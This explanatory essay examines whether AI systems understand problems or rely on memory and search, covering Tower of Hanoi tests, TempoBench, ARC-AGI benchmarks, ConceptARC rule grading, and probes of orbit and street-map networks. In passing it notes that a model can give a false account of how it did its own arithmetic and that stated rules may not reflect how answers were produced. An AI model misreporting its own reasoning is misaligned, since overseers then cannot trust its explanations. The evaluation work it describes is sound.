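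The 15-disk program is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Programming textbooks have used this puzzle for decades to teach functions that call themselves, so a model could write the program from memory. It would be more informative to change a rule. Suppose a disk may move only to a neighbouring peg, so that it can't jump from the first to the third. The standard program now makes illegal moves, but a person who sees why it works can repair it. Move the top n − 1 disks to the far peg, the largest to the middle, the n − 1 back to the start, the largest to the far peg, and the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, or 8 for two disks. (This variant is in some textbooks too, so a real test would need a less familiar rule.)

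Ordinary slips can also produce a collapse. A model that knows the method but gets each move wrong 1% of the time finishes five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts, though its grasp of the puzzle is the same throughout. Critics cited in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* point out that people also falter on long puzzles without pen and paper, and that Shojaee and colleagues gave no human results for comparison. But a constant rate of slips doesn't fully explain the results, because the first mistake would then come at about the same move however many disks there were, and Claude's came earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

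Long, repetitive lists may be a separate source of errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested three leading models on copying strings of 1,000 tokens, made by repeating a short block and then randomly changing some tokens. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained. A list of Tower of Hanoi moves is also repetitive, so a model with a perfect plan might lose its place while writing it out.

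Individual mistakes can be more informative than scores. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test that generates new problems to avoid memorized ones, includes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The first 22 moves are legal. The model then puts disk 5 on top of disk 3, makes another 40 moves and says at move 63 that it has finished. Seven disks require at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six. The model may have been following a remembered pattern for a smaller tower, although one transcript can't establish that.

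These results still matter in late 2026, even though Claude has now produced an enormous proof that passed every check. Claude could try again when the proof checker rejected a faulty step, while the models in the Tower of Hanoi tests had to get every move right without a checker. Current systems can therefore carry out very long exact tasks with a checker, but an overseer whose task has no checker needs to know how far they get without one.

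### Asking which causes mattered

One of the six abilities that Hills requires is giving the right explanation of an outcome. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this that a computer can mark. Each problem describes a machine with a few states. For every combination of state and input, a rule fixes the machine's output and its next state. One example is a program that manages changes to a company's software. On the first day, the tests pass, a reviewer approves, and the change goes forward for review. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the output is "hold".

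TempoBench uses two kinds of question about such a history. A simulation question gives the inputs and asks what the machine does at each step. An attribution question gives the whole history and asks which inputs were necessary for a particular output. On the first day both inputs were necessary, because the change would not have gone forward if either had been missing. On the second day neither was necessary, because a change under review has only one possible next state and the output would have been "hold" whatever the inputs were.

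The models simulated well, getting between 75% and 96% of the steps right. On attribution steps where at least one input was necessary, none got more than a third right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.0% on simulation and 32.1% on attribution. When models without long reasoning got attribution wrong, they nearly always named too many inputs. They listed about 94% of the necessary inputs, but only about half of the inputs they listed were necessary, because they tended to copy the entire condition from the machine's rules.

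Reasoning models, by contrast, wrote more than 20,000 tokens per problem, much of it spent changing an input, running the machine forward and checking whether the output changed. Holzer and colleagues describe this as brute-forcing the answer by simulating branches. It works on small machines, but the number of branches grows quickly. With five yes-or-no inputs at each of ten steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible histories. Someone who notices that a state has only one exit doesn't need to simulate any of them.

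Simulating branches does not obviously show a lack of understanding. Running a correct model of the machine is a good way to answer Woodward's what-if questions, and EQUATION does the same when given a new value of g. The better objection is that the models chose their branches poorly and so missed many necessary inputs.

Holzer and colleagues also hid three-quarters of the machine's rules, which should severely impair a system that works out causes from them. Without long working, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 79.5% to 31.8% on simulation but only from 24.4% to 21.0% on attribution. So the few attributions it got right can't have depended much on the rules, and copying or guessing the condition would explain them. The evidence on V3.2 with long working is mixed. It too did no worse on steps where some input was necessary. But when the researchers included steps where no input was necessary, hiding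 the rules lowered its score from 71.8% to 46.4%, so it apparently used the rules to recognize those steps.

Holzer and colleagues trained small models on such problems, and the models learned some of the skill. One with 8 billion weights went from zero to 15.2% on the attribution steps where some input was necessary, using at most 4,000 tokens per problem. Holzer and colleagues interpret this as structural reasoning that larger models only imitate by brute force, but that claim is too strong for a model that still gets about 85% of those steps wrong. The improvement does show that more training of the right kind helps, so a low score may reflect a lack of such training.

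### What makes such a test valid

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes lead to the same outcome. They recommend changing the conditions until the processes give different results. In one of their examples, a simple rhythmic controller that ignores a robot's sensors walks about as well as controllers that have learned to use them. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the learned controllers get much worse and the simple one carries on. (The more sophisticated system is not always the safer one.)

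To apply this to language models, a tester has to work out in advance what results to expect from each way of answering. The table gives rough predictions for a problem with a short answer.

| Change | Lookup | Search | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same method | Large drop | Little change | Little change |
| One rule different | Gives the answer for the old rule | Little change if the checker has the new rule | Small drop |
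| Many more possible answers | Large drop | Large drop, or much more computing | Little change |
| Less computing time | Little change | Large drop | Small drop |

No single row is enough, because lookup and search each look like understanding in at least one of them. The problems also have to be new, and changing names and numbers may not make them new enough. The model that answered X-ray questions without ever seeing an X-ray did well on new questions because they shared cues with the old ones. TempoBench does better by generating entirely new machines, but training on one batch evidently helps with the next. An overseer would therefore need to know whether the developer had trained the model on problems from the same generator.

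People should take the test as well, under the same conditions, including access to scratch paper. Testing people for potemkins would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask a few hundred students to define the 32 concepts from memory and give the classification questions to those who succeed. If the students also got 28% wrong, the models' failures would show only that the questions were hard or the labels doubtful. An error rate of 3% among students would provide the evidence missing from the keystone argument. The kinds of mistake matter too, since a model could match the students' score and still miss questions that every student gets right.

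A control question can measure an incidental obstacle directly. Before asking for 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a tester can give the model a correct list of 255 moves and ask it to copy the list exactly. A model that can't do this would fail the puzzle even with a perfect plan. A better option is to ask for just one move from a position in the middle of the game. The answer is only a few tokens long, and a model that has grasped the method can find it in a few steps, while blind search has to explore thousands of positions.

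Explanations are useful mainly when they imply a prediction that the tester can check. Language models easily produce fluent explanations, and a model can give a false account of how it did its own arithmetic. If a model explains that the smaller disks in the Tower of Hanoi must first move out of the way, a tester can ask what happens if one peg accepts only small disks, and see whether the model's answer follows from its explanation.

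Cherep and colleagues also draw a warning from animal research, where scientists have often missed abilities because their tests were poor. A model that fails one version of a problem may pass another that requires the same knowledge. In one TempoBench case, answers from DeepSeek or another model could have lost marks for format alone, because any response the marking program can't read scores zero. The warning has limits for an overseer, because a model that fails only on badly worded questions from hospital patients may well have the knowledge, but the hospital can't rely on its answers until someone fixes the wording or the model.

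## Can unfamiliar puzzles keep memory and search out?

A tester who alters a familiar problem may not change it enough, because the system may have practised on something similar. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a test in which every puzzle has its own rule. His paper introducing it, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can reach almost any level of skill by adding training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, even though they now play about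 equally well.

### A puzzle with three grey cells

Chollet's collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, showing a grid before and after some change, and a test grid. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to the test grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is or how to count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, gives two reasons why memorization shouldn't help. Every puzzle is unique, so no stored answer fits, and a handful of examples is too few for a system that learns by finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data.

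*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) uses one of the easiest puzzles as an illustration. The puzzle has three-by-three grids, and each row of the input has one grey cell and two black ones. In one example, the grey cell is on the right in the first row, in the middle in the second and on the left in the third, and the output rows are green, yellow and red. In another example, all three grey cells are on the right, and the whole output is green. The position of the grey cell therefore sets the colour of its row in the output. The test grid has its grey cells on the right, left and middle, so the answer is green, red, yellow.

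A solver can search for the rule by testing possible rules on the examples. Any rule that turns every example input into its output is a candidate. Guessing the output grid directly is hopeless, because nine cells in ten colours allow a billion grids and the solver can't check whether a guess is right.

### How search got in

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, wrote a library of small operations by hand and a program that tried as many sequences of them as time allowed. The program kept the sequences that reproduced a puzzle's examples. A hundred operations make 100 million sequences of four, few enough for a computer to try. This approach solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, the best result among 913 teams, and most entrants used it for the next three years. Much of whatever understanding was involved presumably belonged to the person who chose the operations.

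The examples are a weak checker, though. Other researchers have written programs that generate more instances of the grey-cell puzzle, and these follow different rules. One program keeps to three columns. Another allows wider grids, divides them into left, middle and right regions, and colours each row by the region of its odd cell. Both rules fit all the original examples. Solvers usually choose the rule with the shortest description. CompressARC, which won an ARC Prize award in 2025, relies on this preference and has no prior training. It solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

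Language models raised scores substantially in late 2024. The winner of that year's contest reached about 54% with a model that trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering. Then Chollet and colleagues tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen. It solved 76% at its low-effort setting and 88% at high effort. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set.

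Chollet reported at the time that the low setting made six attempts at each puzzle and cost about $20 per puzzle. The high setting made 1,024 attempts and used roughly 172 times as much computing, or about $3,400 per puzzle at the same price. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. The low setting solved 76% of the puzzles, and the extra attempts solved another 12%. Those additional solutions appear to come from search, but a blind search could not solve 76% in six attempts, so the model must already have been good at selecting which kinds of rule to try.

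### What the price of a puzzle measures

Because of results like this, the organizers report cost as well as accuracy. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Contest entries had to solve 120 puzzles with $50 of computing, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

The criterion exposes a system that gets its score from thousands of attempts, but it doesn't separate search from understanding, because search can be extremely cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches by design, evolving short programs to compress the examples. It solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, for $0.000035 each. That is less than a hundred-thousandth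 of what o3 cost, though the program also solves far fewer puzzles.

Price can also leave out training done before the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* counts the whole cost of training a small network from scratch, including on the test puzzles' own examples. The price of a large language model's answer excludes training, although the model may have spent months in training, some of it on similar puzzles. Computing also gets cheaper every year, so an unchanged program would seem to grow more intelligent if judged by price. An overseer would learn more about search from the number of candidates a system tried than from its price.

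### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules longer, with several steps that depend on each other. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the earlier puzzles. Longer rules make blind search harder, because with a hundred operations to choose from at each step, there are 10¹⁶ candidates for an eight-step rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the first year's contest scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle.

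The defence lasted about another year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on December 4, 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that still used search and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It follows the 2020 method of testing candidate programs for the rule, but gets them from a much better source, a language model. Several copies of the model write and test programs, each in a separate workspace, and a further stage inspects and revises the results.

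The puzzles did not keep memory out either. The *ARC-AGI-3* report notes that a developer can have a model repeatedly invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes. After millions of puzzles, hardly anything in the hidden test is unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of digits and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code.

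ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, therefore uses games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The designers checked that a million random moves would not win any level after the introductory one. They also used a compression test to keep the games different from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

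The scoring is designed to penalize trial and error. In an early preview, the number of actions only broke ties, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a limit of 96,000 steps per game. The current score, described in *Schema* (2026), has a quadratic penalty for using more actions than a person new to the game. A player who needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%.

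But the penalty applies only to actions in the game, not to thinking or calls to software tools. A system that has worked out how a game behaves can try thousands of moves in its own model of the game before it makes one. That is still search, but it helps only if the model is accurate, so a good score is evidence of some grasp of the game whether or not the system searched.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. In December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without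 it, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect for an earlier model. Some of the low scores came from making a system forget its own reasoning, so they are weak evidence about whether it could understand a game.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which blind search in the game can't do. ARC Prize adds that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. More thinking also reduced the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. Under the standard set-up, the medium-effort run scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000, while the maximum-effort run scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. Practice on similar games could also explain the results, since 25 of the games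 are public and a developer could generate more. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Grading the rule as well as the answer

All these scores count correct outputs. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each output. They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle has three test grids (*Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, 2026), and Beger and colleagues count each grid as a task, for a total of 480.

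Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, received the tasks either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. In some runs they could also write and execute Python code. The human answers and rules used for comparison came from an earlier study in which people worked from images. With text and no tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, against 73.0% for people. Gemini got 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, though Claude would have got 72.5% if the markers had accepted grids in the wrong format.

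The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the examples but misses the idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. Four annotators classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time. The table gives results for the runs with tools.

| Model | Right grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
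|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Only about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The gap with o3 could be smaller than that suggests, because the rules for about another 19% were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those came from shortcuts, the total would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and people's rules also mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules, which mentioned cells, rows and values. But people were shown pictures while the models were given digits, and nobody has tested what rules people would find in the digits.

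One puzzle shows both kinds of rule. The input is a single row of coloured cells, and the output is the colour in the middle. o3's rule was to return the middle element, as intended. Claude's was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by code number and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Claude's rule fits the examples and gave the right answer on the test. It would also work on a row with the codes 3, 5, 8, but not on 5, 3, 8, where the middle colour is 3 and the rule would still return 5.

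With images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right without tools and 29.2% with them, yet 40.0% of the rules it gave with tools were the intended ones. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. About half of o3's answers to image tasks contained a visual error of this kind, as did more than three-quarters of Gemini's. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) criticizes accuracy for not separating finding a rule, carrying it out and memorization, and here the models were evidently better at finding rules than at carrying them out.

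The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90% of cases, including when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules worth reading, but a model could still have found the grid first and then a rule to fit it. The rules were also unstable: when the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rule fell into the same class every time on only about 55% of the tasks that could be compared. All three models date from 2025, and nobody has repeated the full study on their successors.

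### Ten test grids for each puzzle

With only three test grids, a model can solve a puzzle using a shortcut that happens to work. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a generator for new puzzles on the same 16 concepts. They checked 1,600 of its puzzles by hand and gave each one ten test grids. Among the models they tested, all with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-27B did best, solving 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

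If the model worked out each puzzle's rule either fully or not at all, and never slipped in applying it, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in about 1%. The actual share lies between these, so the model seems to have worked out some rules fully and many others only partly. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on counting (33%) and on telling same from different (36%). Mondorf and colleagues report no human scores on these puzzles, so part of the shortfall may come from slips that people would make too.

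They also trained a much smaller network, with 18 million weights, on the examples from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the language models. That makes it the best performer in the study by the ordinary standard, but the improvement counts for little by Chollet's because it required eight times as many examples.

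Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activity inside models after they had read a puzzle's examples, and found that in the larger models, puzzles that share a feature tended to produce similar activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were closer together than two with different operations 73% of the time at the point where the effect was strongest, compared with 50% by chance. For shared concepts, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. The models apparently group puzzles more by the operation required than by the concept the designers had in mind. The researchers didn't alter the activity to see what would change, so it is unknown whether the models use this grouping to find their answers.

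### A different understanding or none?

Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules mistakes, which would be hard to justify because such rules fit everything the solver has seen. Which rule is simpler depends on the operations a solver starts with, so the usual reply that the intended rule is simpler may not hold for every solver. "The middle one" is a short description for a solver that sees a row of coloured squares, but for one that reads lists of numbers, sorting them is as basic as finding the middle. Chollet deliberately built human starting points into the puzzles, so a solver with different ones may be answering a slightly different question.

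Some of the unintended rules are fairly good. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is a reasonable definition of being outside, but the rule fails because it applies to individual cells instead of whole objects. A magenta square three cells wide, lying outside, would lose its border and keep its centre, because the central cell touches nothing black. Claude's rule about the second-smallest code number is much harder to defend, since the codes are arbitrary.

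Renumbering the colours would help to decide such cases. For puzzles where a model gave a working rule that depends on the code numbers, a tester could swap the numbers in the test grid so that the stated and intended rules give different answers, then have the model apply the rule it has already found. If its answers follow the stated rule, the model has a real rule, though not the one people have. If they follow the intended rule, the model grasped that rule but described it badly. If they follow neither, the first success was probably luck or came from a pattern the model can't describe.

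Another check is whether a model can use its rule for more than filling in a grid. The benchmark from Beger, Yi and Mitchell applies the potemkin tests of defining, classifying, generating and editing to ARC puzzles, with the definition written as a program. It adds a fifth task, working backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the ordinary answers right on ARC-AGI-1, but those three models and two open ones got all five tasks right on only 21–58% of puzzles. Independent errors explain some of that, since a model that got each task right 89% of the time would get all five right on 56% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the models got all five right only 1–8% of the time. Nobody has given the five tasks to ordinary people, and most of the models ran at low effort.

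That benchmark marks answers against the intended rule, so a model that consistently followed a different rule would fail. Marking each model against the program it wrote avoids this problem. The models often contradicted their own programs, even when those were correct, so a different but consistent understanding can't explain all their failures. An overseer could handle an odd rule more easily than these contradictions, because anyone who has read the rule can work out which grids it will get wrong.

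## Does accurate prediction show that a system has learned the underlying law?

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse, faster when close to the sun and slower when far away. Astronomers could use his rules to predict the position of Mars very accurately, but the rules covered only orbits and did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also covers falling stones, tides and bodies not yet seen. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune after working out that an unknown planet must be pulling Uranus off its expected path.

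A neural network that predicts well might have found patterns in the data, as Kepler did, or an underlying law, as Newton did, and its score on familiar cases could be the same either way. The difference matters to an overseer because a law can carry over to conditions that the data never covered. Researchers have studied this with simulated planets and city streets, where they know the right answer, and with the protein and weather models that scientists use.

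### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each body's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems the predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

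They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task, to output the gravitational force on a planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it estimated the rest poorly. To find the law implied by such estimates, they fine-tuned it on thousands more solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On one sample the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. On another it was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which would make the force repeatedly rise and fall as a planet moved away from the sun. Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's.

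Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so these sines and cosines may only describe errors that have no pattern. But the method works when the estimates are good. The researchers also wrote a program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar cases in its memory. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its estimates on all five samples. That program is little more than LOOK-UP with a patch, which suggests that the transformer mainly lacked the right variables.

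A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. No network could infer the mass from the path, so the task may have been unfair. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, so only the distance still varied. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The best formula was then m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance, but far too fast, and leaves out the second mass.

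Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did little better. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, with no hint that the numbers were forces. All three could surely have recited Newton's law, which makes the problem easy because force times squared distance is constant within one solar system. Yet most of their estimates were poor. This result is evidence that a model can recite a law without recognizing where it applies, but it is weaker evidence about current systems, since the test covered only five solar systems and developers have since replaced all three models.

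### The inductive bias probe

A bad result on one quantity might be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data leave several open. If a network organizes its inputs by their true state (for planets, their masses, relative positions and velocities), it should generalize in terms of that state after a few examples of something new. The probe works as follows when there are finitely many states:

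1. The tester chooses a rule φ that gives the true state φ(x) for any input x.
2. The tester makes up a small dataset D by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, and listing some inputs with their labels.
3. A copy of the network trains on D and then predicts labels for other inputs. Call its prediction f_D(x).
4. The tester repeats this with many datasets, starting from a fresh copy each time, and compares the predictions for pairs of inputs x and x′.

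Two scores summarize the comparison. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states:

R-IB = P(f_D(x) = f_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(f_D(x) = f_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

P is the probability over random datasets and pairs of inputs.

One system in the experiments is a marker that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. An input is a list of moves, and the state is where the marker ends up. Inputs J ("right") and K ("right, right, left") both end at position 2. Inputs L ("right, right") and M ("right, right, right, left") both end at position 3. The table gives the predictions of three imaginary networks for J, K, L and M, in that order.

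| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Network that tracks position | Network that goes by the last move | Network that goes by which moves are legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

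For the network that relies on the last move, the pairs with the same state are J–K and L–M. Comparing both pairs on four datasets gives eight comparisons. The predictions agree in four of them, so R-IB is 0.5. The other four pairs give 16 comparisons, and the predictions agree in 12, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. The network that relies on legal moves doesn't distinguish positions 2 and 3, because both allow all three moves. Even the network that tracks position gets 0.5 for D-IB, because half the datasets give both positions the same label. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

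On the five-position line, a transformer whose predicted moves were always legal scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, and much of the time it was confusing boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to draw the board, its drawings often had the wrong discs but allowed exactly the right moves. Training a network to predict the next move does not directly reward it for learning more than which moves are legal.

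The probe can also miss useful knowledge. A transformer with no Othello training scored about as well as the trained one for respecting state (0.71) and better for distinguishing it (0.84). Yet when both learned to predict which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained network clearly had reusable information about the board, even though a hundred examples weren't enough to reveal it.

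### Impossible streets

In an earlier experiment on whether a flawed inner map leads to failures, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes that allowed for varying traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips. The researchers then tried to draw the street map that the directions implied. The map from the randomly trained network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Random errors didn't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* quotes Vafa as saying that the AI "didn't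 really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones. The table shows how many trips remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, allowing for traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

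The shortest routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. The share of valid trips fell by 30 percentage points, so the network failed to produce a valid route on most trips with a detour.

But the network with the impossible map handled detours almost perfectly. It was bad at recognizing when two routes had led to the same corner but good at telling different corners apart, which matters more for avoiding impossible turns. It had also been trained on far more data than the others. Its size alone doesn't explain its success, since the network trained on traffic-adjusted routes was just as large and did worst. The most likely reason is that its training routes were random and included every sort of wrong turn, so it was already used to detours. The variety of a network's training routes was therefore a better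 guide to whether it would fail than the coherence of its map.

### A Keplerian and a Newtonian network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word. Every bin began with a random internal code, so bin 3,000 was initially no more similar to bin 3,001 than to bin 17. The network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from its codes, R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly has little chance of working out a force that depends on distance.

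Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors grow as the network predicted one step after another, until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved this, because the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With up to 100 past positions available, the network's internal activity encoded the length and width of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). They call this a Keplerian model, one that fits a curve to the past positions and continues it.

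Next they shortened the context, the stretch of past positions the network can use, to two. They chose two because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. For example, a stone in a vacuum has fallen 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. With a = 9.8, the formula gives 39.2 − 4.9 + 9.8 = 44.1 metres after three, which is correct. A network with only two positions has very little curve to fit, so its easiest course is to work out the acceleration, which for a planet depends on the sun's pull. The network did encode the force almost exactly (R² about 0.999), and its grip on the ellipse loosened to about 0.9.

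Vafa and colleagues found a fault in one design, so their result doesn't show that transformers can't find physical laws. But the reply doesn't establish that accurate prediction is evidence of a law. The Keplerian network predicted better than the Newtonian one because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, and anyone who chose between them by score would have picked the network that represented force less accurately.

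The researchers also supplied part of the answer. They cut the context to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Scientists studying a new subject wouldn't have that knowledge. Every sun in the simulations also has the same mass. If the masses varied, the network would need at least a third position to determine how strongly the sun pulls.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the mechanism will perform far better on cases unlike its training data. One could test this by having a passing star knock a planet into a new orbit. The Newtonian network would need only two positions from the new orbit to predict the next one, while the Keplerian network would still have dozens of positions from the old ellipse in its context.

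### Drug molecules in ruined pockets

Drug researchers rely on models that seem to have gaps similar to those in these small orbit networks. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together in space, using the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. A prediction usually counts as correct if it places the ligand within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 achieves this for about 81% of ligands, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

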